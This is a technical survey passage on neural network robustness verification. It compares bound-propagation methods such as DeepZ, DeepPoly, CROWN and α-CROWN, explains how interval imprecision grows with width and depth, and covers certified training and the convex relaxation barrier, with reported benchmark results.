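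A GPU may add the terms of a sum in any order, and different orders can round to different results. GPUPoly therefore stores every coefficient as a small interval that covers all of these results. This keeps the analysis sound but rules out existing matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own routines.

GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. If the layers were dense, with about 29,400 neurons each, full back-substitution would take around 3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, far more than any GPU can do in that time. GPUPoly avoids much of this work by using the small windows of convolutional layers and by skipping substitutions that a test shows cannot improve the result.

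Memory remains a limit. To analyse ten images at a time on a six-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly needed 21.3 GB in Neuton and 24.0 GB in the widely used library auto_LiRPA.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN

Two other methods from 2018, Fast-Lin and CROWN, also substitute linear bounds backwards. They differ from each other in the lower bound they use for an unstable ReLU.

Fast-Lin makes the lower bound parallel to the upper one, so y lies in the same band as in DeepZ, between λx and λx + h. This is why the two methods are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks. Fast-Lin works backwards, and when it replaces a term cy, it gets cλx whatever the sign of c, plus a constant that is either 0 or ch. DeepZ works forwards and gets the same term cλx, and its noise symbol contributes the same constant at one end of its range.

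CROWN allows the lower bound to have a different slope from the upper bound. For ReLU, it usually chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 using the same area comparison as DeepPoly, so the two methods are essentially the same on ReLU networks.

A smaller area does not always lead to a tighter result. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], y = max(0, x), and the next layer computes y − 0.5x. (The next layer can recover x from another neuron, such as max(0, x + 1), which equals x + 1 on this interval.) Since y − 0.5x equals |x|/2, its true range is [0, 0.5].

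- DeepZ writes y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε. Subtracting 0.5x leaves 0.25 + 0.25ε, which gives the exact range [0, 0.5].
- DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0, which leaves −0.5x as the lower bound, and gets [−0.5, 0.5].

For y on its own, DeepPoly gets the exact range [0, 1], while DeepZ gets [−0.5, 1]. DeepZ keeps more of the dependence on x, but DeepPoly excludes negative outputs, so neither method is always tighter on ReLU networks.

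For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly's region for a neuron always lies inside DeepZ's if both start from the same input range. DeepPoly uses the same two parallel lines as DeepZ, except where the function bends in only one direction over the range. If l is positive, it raises the lower line to the line joining the two ends of the curve, and if u is negative or zero, it lowers the upper line to that same line.

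### Optimised slopes

The lower bound y ≥ λx is sound for every slope λ between 0 and 1. For y − 0.5x, a slope of 0.5 gives the exact lower bound of 0, while slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.5. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron, so area in the xy-plane does not determine it.

**α-CROWN** treats the lower slope of each unstable neuron as an adjustable parameter. It repeatedly runs back-substitution, computes how the final bound would change with each slope, and moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves the bound. Every setting of the slopes gives a sound bound, so the method can stop after any number of steps.

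In the example network, the choice of slopes determines whether the proof succeeds. For x5 and x6, slopes of 0 and 1 give equal areas, so the area rule allows either. Singh and colleagues use 0. With a slope of 1, the lower bound on x7 would be x3 + x4 = 2·x1, so x7 would range over [−2, 3]. The neuron that computes x9 would become unstable, and the area rule would give it a slope of 1 too. The lower bound on x11 − x12 would then be 2·x1 + 1, which can be as low as −1, so the proof would fail.

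α-CROWN could recover from that start. If the three lower slopes are λ5, λ6 and λ9, back-substitution gives

x11 − x12 ≥ 1 − 2·λ9·max(λ5, λ6)

The bound is −1 when all three slopes are 1. Once the slopes have fallen to 0.7, the bound is 0.02, which proves the property. When the slopes are 0, the bound equals the true minimum of 1.

Each step of the optimisation repeats the whole back-substitution, so the optimisation is slow. Kern and colleagues measured its effect on networks with activation functions other than ReLU. On an MNIST network with six layers of 500 sigmoid neurons, it raised the number of images that α-CROWN verified from 27 to 33 out of 100, and the total time from 16 to 3,185 seconds. On a similar tanh network, the number rose from 10 to 20 and the time from 19 to 3,579 seconds. They used only four processor cores for each run, so the times on a GPU would be much shorter.

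Optimisation also needs a formula that gives a sound line for every slope. For ReLU this is easy, because only the lower slope varies and the line always passes through the origin. Smooth functions are harder, and developers of verifiers have usually worked out the formulas by hand for each one. SLiR, the method that Kern and colleagues propose, starts from the slope instead. For a function f and a slope m, it computes the offset

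b = max (f(x) − m·x) for x in [l, u]

The line m·x + b then lies above f everywhere in the range, and taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a line that lies below f. For sigmoid and tanh, the analyser only has to check the two ends of the range and the points where the function's slope equals m. If a function has no formula for those points, SLiR encloses it between two chains of straight segments once, before the optimisation starts, and then works with the segments.

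The table shows how many of 100 images each method verified on four-layer convolutional MNIST networks, before and after optimisation. GELU and Swish are smooth functions that many recent language and vision models use in place of ReLU. Mish and LiSHT are less common.

| Activation function | No attack found | α-CROWN before | α-CROWN after | SLiR before | SLiR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
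| Swish | 86 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |

In this test, the initial lines mattered more than the optimisation. For Mish, α-CROWN breaks the function into a chain of simpler ones and relaxes each, and 20 optimisation steps for each output bound did not recover the precision this lost. Better lines were not enough on every network. On a CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, neither method verified any of the images, although attacks had failed on 56 of them.

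### Measurements against zonotopes

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ in 2019. On an MNIST network with nine fully connected layers and ordinary training, DeepPoly verified 69% of images when every pixel could change by up to 0.01, and DeepZ verified 46%. On a wider network with 4,106 hidden neurons, DeepPoly verified 79% and DeepZ verified 58%. DeepPoly also left fewer neurons unstable, as it did on the example network.

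The differences were larger with smooth activation functions. On a sigmoid network with pixel changes of up to 0.03, DeepPoly verified 80% and DeepZ 23%. On a tanh network with changes of up to 0.015, DeepPoly verified 94% and DeepZ 1%.

On large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the two methods were much closer.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Verified by DeepZ | Verified by DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
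|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

The second row contradicts Singh and colleagues' statement that DeepPoly was always more precise than the other tools on their benchmarks. DeepZ also verified slightly more images than DeepPoly on a small convolutional network trained with DiffAI, for changes of up to 0.1. This fits the case of y − 0.5x, where the zonotope is tighter. DeepPoly's advantage appeared at larger changes, which make more neurons unstable.

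Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Singh, Sarita and colleagues built a verifier that keeps both linear bounds and a zonotope for every neuron. On all 32 of their networks, it was slower than DeepPoly and exactly as precise, so the zonotopes didn't help there.

### Which method is faster

In the 2019 results, DeepPoly was up to 4 times as fast as DeepZ on the fully connected MNIST networks with ReLU and up to 7 times as fast on the CIFAR-10 ones. But it was 3 to 10 times slower on the large convolutional networks in the table. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the sparse sums in convolutional layers, which DeepZ could exploit better.

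In August 2026, Das and colleagues found DeepPoly 8.08 times slower than DeepZ on an MNIST network, although the network's layers are fully connected. DeepZ finished the 750,000 queries in about 80 minutes. At that ratio, DeepPoly would need between ten and eleven hours. They called DeepPoly impractically slow for their study and left it out.

They don't give a reason for the slowdown, but the two experiments differ in how many inputs vary. In 2019 every pixel could change, so the zonotope started with 784 noise symbols for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The 2026 queries keep most pixels fixed, so it starts with far fewer. Das and colleagues also used a network trained with the certified patch defence, which probably leaves few neurons unstable and adds few new symbols.

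Back-substitution benefits much less from fixed pixels, because the coefficients still have to pass through every hidden layer. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 inputs vary in the ten-layer network and only 50 neurons in each layer are unstable. The zonotope analysis then needs about 2.7 billion multiplications, down from 32.5 billion when all inputs vary and half the neurons are unstable. Back-substitution still needs about 73 billion, even if it skips the fixed inputs. This is 27 times as many as the zonotope analysis needs, up from about 3 times as many.

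DeepPoly was faster in 2019 even though, by these counts, it needs more multiplications in both cases. The software and hardware probably account for much of that result. Singh and colleagues ran both verifiers on ordinary processors, while Das and colleagues used a machine with an A100 GPU, which efficiently handles the single large matrix product in each zonotope layer. The 2019 speeds are therefore a poor guide to which method is faster on current hardware, especially when few inputs vary.

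### Standings in the verification competition

Linear bounds with optimised slopes have the best record in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. α,β-CROWN, which builds on α-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Kern and colleagues. It runs back-substitution on GPUs and, when one analysis fails, splits the problem into cases by branching. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for the multipliers that bring the branching constraints into back-substitution.

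## How imprecision grows with width and depth

The example network has only two hidden layers of two neurons, and every cheap method already gives some of its neurons ranges that are too wide. The error has three sources:

- In each affine layer, interval analysis forgets how the incoming neurons depend on one another. Zonotopes and linear bounds keep this information.
- All three methods add slack at unstable neurons, because they enclose the bent graph of ReLU in a larger shape.
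- Slack widens the ranges of later neurons, so more of them count as unstable and add slack of their own.

The last effect is a cascade, which already starts at x7. The zonotope's loose range for x7 makes the next ReLU unstable, while DeepPoly treats the same ReLU as stable. The difference x9 − x7 is always 0, which DeepPoly records exactly, but the zonotope allows any value in [−0.75, 1].

### The interval error without activations

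Affine layers alone are enough to make interval analysis very imprecise. The radius of a range is half its width. For a layer with weight matrix W, interval analysis multiplies the input radii by |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of W's entries. After two such layers, it has multiplied them by |W₂|·|W₁|. The true radii are the input radii multiplied by |W₂·W₁|, where positive and negative terms cancel before the absolute values are taken.

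A Hadamard matrix shows how large the difference can be. It is an n × n matrix H with entries 1 and −1 whose rows are perpendicular. If H is also symmetric, H·H equals n times the identity matrix. Both hidden layers of the example network use the 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Symmetric Hadamard matrices exist whenever n is a power of two.

Suppose all n inputs lie in [−1, 1] and two consecutive layers without ReLU both have the weights H. Each neuron in the first layer adds or subtracts n inputs, so its radius is n, and interval analysis finds this exactly. In the second layer, interval analysis adds n radii of n and gets n². But the second layer's output is H·H·x = n·x, so each neuron equals n times one input and its true radius is n. For n = 1,024, interval analysis gives 1,048,576 instead of 1,024. Each further pair of such layers multiplies the overestimate by n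 again.

Hadamard matrices are an unusual choice of weights, but random weights also give large errors. Suppose each weight is 1/√n with a random sign. Interval analysis multiplies the radius by n · 1/√n = √n at every layer, so L layers multiply it by n^(L/2).

The true radius barely grows. For L ≥ 2, an entry of the product of the L weight matrices is a sum of n^(L−1) terms, each of size n^(−L/2) and with a random sign. Its variance is therefore n^(L−1) · n^(−L) = 1/n. For large n the entry is roughly normally distributed, with an average absolute value of √(2/π)/√n. Adding up n such entries gives a true radius of about √(2n/π). Interval analysis therefore overestimates the radius by a factor of about

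√(π/2) · n^((L−1)/2)

For n = 1,000 the factor is about 40 with two layers and 1,250 with three. With ten layers it is about 40 trillion.

Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact on all these networks. Both methods multiply the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so they compute |W₂·W₁| and can introduce error only at activations.

### Tightness at initialisation

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies the same ratio for more general weights. It defines the **tightness** of interval bounds as the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the radius that interval analysis computes. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and 0.01 means they are a hundred times too wide.

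For two affine layers, the tightness is 1 for every input box only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have contributions of opposite sign. Each path passes through one hidden neuron, and its contribution is the product of its two weights. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition but severely restrict what a network can compute. Other weights can satisfy it too, but they leave little freedom in the choice of signs. If the product W₂·W₁ is a d × d matrix and neither the weights nor the product's entries include a zero, the signs in one row and one column of the product determine all its other signs. For d = 1,000, only 1,999 of the million signs can be chosen freely.

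At initialisation, when the weights are random, the condition almost never holds. Mao and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0 and compare the average true radius with the average interval radius. For two affine layers with a hidden width of d, the tightness is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)), so the overestimate grows with the square root of the width. A width of 500 gives a tightness of 0.056, or ranges about 18 times too wide. A width of 1,000 gives a factor of 25. This is less than the 40 for weights of equal size, because many normally distributed weights are close to 0 and add little to the interval radius.

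For L layers, the tightness is provably at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the smallest hidden width. Ten layers of width 1,000 therefore give ranges at least ten million times as wide as the true ones. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Rescaling the initial weights does not improve the tightness, because it changes the true radius and the interval radius by the same factor.

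Adding a ReLU layer between two affine layers raises the tightness at initialisation by a factor of about √2, because roughly half of the neurons output 0, which has the same effect as halving the width. This result holds for input boxes so small that no neuron is unstable, so it measures only the imprecision from dependencies that interval analysis does not track, and excludes the slack at activations. Mao and colleagues compared this local measure with exact values on a small trained convolutional network for MNIST. The error was at most 0.5% for pixel changes of up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

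### A limit that no choice of weights removes

Interval analysis cannot prove some true properties, whichever network one chooses. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* for three points on a line. The inputs −2 and 2 are labelled negative and the input 0 is labelled positive, and the network classifies an input by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the network should still give the right sign when any of these inputs changes by less than 1.

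A network with two ReLUs does this:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

This equals 1 − |x|, which is positive exactly when x lies strictly between −1 and 1. For inputs in [−r, r], the true minimum is 1 − r. Interval analysis treats both ReLUs as able to equal r at once and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it proves that the output is positive only for r below 0.5.

Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis cannot prove the property for every r below 1, whichever network is used. A continuous function with the required signs must be 0 at both −1 and 1. They prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, then for some smaller interval strictly between them, the output range computed by interval analysis includes that value. Here the value is 0, so for some interval inside (−1, 1) the analysis cannot show that f is positive.

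A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where each point can change by up to α and α is at most 1. Some of these networks classify all the points correctly under these changes, but interval analysis cannot prove this for any of them when there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, a proof is impossible with nine or more points.

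Linear bounds give the exact lower bound on f. The upper bounds on its two ReLUs are 0.5x + 0.5r and −0.5x + 0.5r, which add up to r, so the lower bound on f is 1 − r. Zonotopes give the same result.

Despite the limits of interval analysis, the interval universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a network whose interval bounds come as close as one likes to the function's true ranges. For the three points, there is therefore a network that interval analysis can prove correct for changes of up to 0.99, though not for all changes below 1. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and extends it to floating-point networks, for which the interval bounds can even match the rounded function exactly. These theorems show that suitable networks exist,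 but not that training can find them.

### Slack at unstable neurons

For zonotopes and linear bounds, the error starts at unstable neurons and grows faster than the input region. When a neuron's range is [−r, r], the band that DeepZ puts around its ReLU has height r/2, so the slack at that neuron is proportional to r. Wider ranges also include 0 more often, so when r is small, the number of unstable neurons is roughly proportional to r. The total slack is then proportional to r², while the true ranges of later neurons grow only in proportion to r.

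One example is a random network with 1,000 inputs and layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons without biases. Each weight has magnitude √(2/1000), about 0.045, and a random sign. This is the usual scale for ReLU networks because it keeps values about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are scaled so that the neurons' values before ReLU have a standard deviation of 1.

If each input can change by up to 0.01, every neuron in the first layer has a radius of 1,000 × 0.045 × 0.01, or about 0.45. A neuron is unstable if its original value is within 0.45 of 0, which is true for 35% of a normal distribution. In the second layer, the true radius is about 0.36, the zonotope radius is about 1.5, and the box radius is 10. The new noise symbols from the first layer's ReLUs contribute 1.17 of the zonotope radius.

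| Largest change to each input | Unstable in layer 1 | Layer 2, true ranges | Layer 2, zonotope | Layer 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 28% | 87% | 100% |

For the smaller change, the zonotope is nearly exact, while the box is already imprecise. For the larger change, the zonotope more than triples the number of unstable neurons. In the third layer, the slack from the second layer alone gives each neuron a radius of about 11, so the zonotope analysis treats practically every neuron as unstable. With true ranges, about 28% of neurons would still be unstable.

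Width has a similar effect. While few neurons are unstable, the ratio of the new slack to the true radius in the second layer is about n·ε/3, where n is both the number of inputs and the number of neurons in the layer, and ε is the largest allowed change. Doubling n therefore has the same effect on this ratio as doubling ε. The ratio is 0.33 in the first row of the table and 3.3 in the second. Trained weights are not random, so these numbers illustrate how the cascade works but do not predict the error on a real network.

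Part of the slack comes from the region over which a verifier chooses its lines. Chiu and colleagues separate the **geometric loss**, which comes from enclosing the possible inputs of a ReLU layer in a larger set, from the **functional loss**, which comes from bounding ReLU by linear functions over that set. α-CROWN substitutes through affine layers exactly, but it still has a geometric loss because it chooses each ReLU line from a box of separate input ranges. In the example network, any linear upper bound on x5 + x6 that holds on the whole box must be at least 4 at the corner x3 = x4 = 2, even though that corner lies outside the diamond of values that x3 and x4 can take together.

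The geometric loss can also grow with width. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) considers ReLU inputs in an n-dimensional Euclidean ball centred at 0, which ordinary bound propagation encloses in a box. The best linear bound over the ball is at most √n times tighter than the box-based bound, or about 32 times for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

### Measurements on trained networks

The cascade also appears in trained networks. Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons in two fully connected MNIST networks, and the cascade explains why DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ in both. The two methods compute the same ranges for the first layer's ReLU inputs, so the whole difference arises in later layers, from the slack each method adds as it propagates the ranges.

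A larger network is not always harder to verify. Singh and colleagues obtained the following results on three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel changes of up to 0.001.

| Hidden neurons | Hidden layers | Verified by DeepPoly | Verified by DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 6 | 65% | 42% |
| 1,810 | 9 | 53% | 33% |
| 7,178 | 7 | 84% | 64% |

Both methods did worst on the deepest network and best on the one with the most neurons. Three networks are too few to separate the effects of width, depth and training, but the results are consistent with depth having a stronger effect than width.

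Newer evidence on depth comes from engineering, where a neural network often replaces a slow simulation inside an optimisation problem. The solver represents the phase of each ReLU with a binary variable and needs a range for each neuron's input. Loose ranges slow it down. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compared more than 1,000 trained networks in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*. Pruning tightened the ranges steadily, and the effect compounded with depth, so deep and narrow networks gained the most. Pruning also made solving 10 to 10,000 times as fast, with a moderate loss of accuracy. They attribute the speedup partly to the tighter ranges and partly to smaller problems with fewer binary variables.

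In transformers, layer normalisation can stop ranges from growing with depth. It shifts and rescales a vector of d values so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to d, which means no value can exceed √(d − 1) in size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares an analysis that uses these two equations as constraints with one that does not. Without the constraints, the range after normalisation depends on the error from all earlier operations. The constraints limit its width to at most 2·|γ|·√(d − 1) at any depth, where γ is the learned scale of that output.

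This guarantee is weak in practice. For d = 768 and γ = 1, it allows values between about −28 and 28, although typical magnitudes after normalisation are around 1. It holds for every possible input, so it is no tighter for the small region that a robustness proof considers. The ranges can also still grow between two normalisation steps.

### Training networks for tight bounds

The theory for networks at initialisation does not apply after training. In **certified training**, developers train a network so that its bounds stay tight. DiffAI is an early example. The version that uses interval analysis is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

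Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network. PGD trains only on images from projected gradient descent attacks. COLT is a certified training method that does not use interval bounds. IBP-R trains against attacks and adds a small penalty based on interval bounds. SABR computes interval bounds for a small box inside the allowed region, and IBP computes them for the whole region. The table gives their results for pixel changes of up to 2/255. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the classification.

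| Training | Accuracy | Interval tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Interval ranges are about a thousand times too wide after PGD training and only about 1.25 times too wide after IBP training, but the IBP-trained network misclassifies many more images. Certification does not require very tight interval bounds, since IBP-R has the highest certified share even though its ranges are about 30 times too wide (a tightness of 0.033). A more precise verifier can prove properties of such a network that interval analysis cannot.

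Tighter bounds are more of an advantage when the changes to an image are larger. At 8/255, IBP reaches a tightness of 0.977 and certifies 31.0% of images, compared with 26.7% for COLT. Its accuracy on unchanged images is only 42.2%, while PGD's is 69.3%.

Even the best provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. According to Hwang and colleagues, networks without robustness guarantees exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. The second figure appears to count only certified images. Mao and colleagues report 63.3% certified accuracy for a wide network trained with SABR, slightly above that limit, and 79.9% accuracy on unchanged images. Measured on unchanged images, the gap is closer to 20 percentage points than to 36. Certified accuracy has risen slowly, since Mirman and colleagues gave the best figure as 60.5% in 2021.

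With IBP training, extra width helps more than extra depth. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured how many training images interval analysis could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they instead varied the width of a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard size, the share kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified share at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. Their table shows IBP's certified share at 8/255 falling from 34.2% to 34.0%, although they write that width helped in every setting.

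Width helps partly because narrow layers force a network to mix its inputs. Suppose a network compresses a very high-dimensional input to k random directions and then reconstructs it. Although points that lie in those k directions come back unchanged, interval analysis widens a box's radius by a factor of about 2k/π. Even the smallest box that contains all the outputs is wider than the input box by a factor of about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can copy each value separately, which adds no error.

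Penalizing wide output ranges too heavily during training lowers a network's accuracy. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) adds the width of the computed output range, multiplied by a factor β, to the training loss. From β = 0.05 upward, the computed range matched the range of sampled outputs on both of the paper's benchmarks. A larger β could then shrink the range only by making the network's output vary less, which reduced accuracy.

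### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Certified training often works worse with a more precise method than with interval analysis, though one would expect the opposite. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods on the same MNIST network. It first scores each method's precision by the share of images the method can verify, across a range of pixel changes, on a network with ordinary training. It then trains the network with each method and measures the share of images certified for changes of up to 0.3.

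| Method | Precision score on an ordinary network | Certified after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses exact relations for affine layers and stable neurons but only constant bounds for unstable ones. CROWN-IBP (R) computes the hidden ranges with boxes and uses back-substitution only for the outputs.

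A strictly tighter method can prove everything a looser one proves about the same network, so the best possible network for the tighter method is at least as good as the best one for the looser method. hBox is strictly tighter than boxes, so its worse result must come from training, the search for good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues trace the problem to two properties. The first is **continuity**. Training follows the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the weights and doesn't show where the loss will jump. DeepPoly's choice of lower bound can cause such a jump. If a ReLU has the input range [−1, 0.99], the area rule selects y ≥ 0. If the range becomes [−1, 1.01], the rule selects y ≥ x, and the neuron's lower bound drops from 0 to −1. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same problem in its final step. hBox jumps when a neuron becomes unstable, because it then discards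 the relation between the neuron's input and output.

The second property is **sensitivity**, or how irregularly the bounds change with the weights. DeepZ's bounds are continuous, since its slope u/(u − l) changes smoothly, but they are highly sensitive. Interval bounds are continuous and insensitive, which makes them easier to optimise despite their imprecision.

This explanation fits all five results in the table but does not provide an easy remedy. Jovanović and colleagues modified existing relaxations to improve their continuity or sensitivity, but the changes often made another property worse. A developer can still train with one method and verify with another, like Mao and colleagues, who trained networks with interval bounds and certified them with a more precise verifier.

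## The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

DeepPoly keeps only two of the triangle's three sides so that back-substitution produces a single expression. An analyser can instead keep all three sides for every unstable neuron, combine them with the affine layers' equations in one linear program, and have a solver find the bounds, as Ehlers did in 2017. If the solver also computes the range of every neuron, no method that encloses each ReLU using only its own input range can be more precise. Even so, this method fails to prove many true properties.

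### One linear program for the whole network

The program has a variable for each input, each affine sum and each ReLU output. Each affine sum and each stable ReLU adds one equation, and each unstable ReLU adds the three inequalities that define its triangle. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and half the ReLUs unstable needs 15,000 equations and 15,000 inequalities.

The linear program keeps all the earlier variables, so it avoids the projections and hulls needed to compute a polyhedron for each layer. The solver only finds the largest or smallest value of one expression at a time, and it never has to list the exponentially many lower bounds that back-substitution would produce if it used both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

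Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges. To get the tightest l and u for a neuron's triangle, the analyser minimises and maximises the neuron's input subject to the constraints of all earlier layers. The network above therefore requires 20,000 linear programs for each image, and the programs for deeper layers are larger. The analyser can solve the programs for one layer in parallel, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next.

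The linear program can be more precise than DeepPoly because it uses both lower bounds on each ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, while DeepPoly keeps only one. For y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], DeepPoly bounds y − 0.5x by [−0.5, 0.5], while the linear program finds the exact range [0, 0.5]. The solver can combine the two lower bounds, with weights 1 − λ and λ, into y ≥ λx, which is the adjustable lower bound of α-CROWN. If both methods use the same ranges for the ReLU inputs, α-CROWN with the best possible slopes matches the linear program's bound, and no choice of slopes gives a tighter one.

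### The result on the example network

On the example network, the linear program gives the same ranges as DeepPoly. It allows x7 = 3, although the true maximum is 2. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 and x4 both equal 1, so x5 and x6 are also 1 in the real network. The triangles allow x5 and x6 to each reach 0.5 · 1 + 1 = 1.5, so x7 can reach 3.

Using all three sides of each triangle doesn't help here, because only one of them bounds the ReLU from above, and DeepPoly already uses it. The ranges can't be tightened either, since [−2, 2] is exact for both x3 and x4.

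The pairs (x5, x6) that the program allows fill the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] except for the corner where x5 + x6 exceeds 3. This region has an area of 3.5, compared with 4 for the whole square and 2 for the true set, where x5 + x6 ≤ 2.

### Methods that cannot do better

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) describes most of the fast verifiers of its time in one framework. The framework covers methods that handle affine layers exactly or over-approximate them, and that enclose each activation between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over its input range. These include interval analysis, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. The **optimal relaxation** in this framework uses the smallest convex set containing each activation's graph over that range, which for ReLU is a triangle. This is optimal for each activation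 separately, but not for the network as a whole.

The framework also covers dual methods, which attach adjustable multipliers to the constraints and search for the multipliers that give the best bound. PyRAT does this with constrained zonotopes. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the original relaxation.

A dual method gives the same bound for the exact ReLU as for its triangle relaxation. The multipliers separate the problem by neuron, leaving each neuron with a linear expression to minimise over the graph of the ReLU. A linear expression reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph, so the minimum is the same over the graph as over the triangle.

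Salman and colleagues call this common limit the **convex relaxation barrier**. It doesn't apply to exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations (which use quadratic constraints and can relate neurons in the same layer), or methods that split the problem into cases. On the example network, three cases are enough for the exact bound on x7. If x3 ≤ 0, x5 is 0 and the program gives x7 ≤ 2. If x3 ≥ 0, the program still allows x7 = 3, so the analyser has to split again on the sign of x4. Both resulting cases are linear and give x7 ≤ 2.

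### Measuring the gap

The theorems show that no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the linear program, but they don't show how far the linear program's bounds are from the true values. To measure this gap, Salman and colleagues solved the full program, with optimal ranges for every neuron, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They estimate that checking ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons takes about 100,000 linear programs. At ten seconds each, these would take roughly eleven days on one machine. This estimate counts one program per neuron, and computing both ends of every neuron's range would double the total. They solved about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time, or about seven seconds per program.

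Their first experiment measured **robust error**, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error because each success is a real error. A verifier gives an upper bound because it counts every image without a proof as a possible error. The table shows results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Fast-Lin gives the same bounds as the fast dual method that Salman and colleagues ran. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time.

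| Training | Largest pixel change | Error on unchanged images | Attack | Exact solver | Linear program | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
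| For verification | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 39.2% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

On every network in this experiment that was not trained for verification, the linear program removed between 3% and 36% of the gap between Fast-Lin and the attack. Weak attacks could account for part of the remaining gap, but the exact solver shows that much of it comes from the relaxation. In the second row, where the network has only 200 hidden neurons, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 percentage points of the linear program's 61.6% bound come from the relaxation.

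The second experiment used larger networks, including convolutional ones and one with nine layers of 500 neurons. For each image, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that a verifier could prove safe and the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. On MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change proved safe. On all the CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. These figures are less certain because the computation limited the experiment to ten images from each data set and there was no exact solver to find the true value.

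### Relaxing a ReLU together with its affine input

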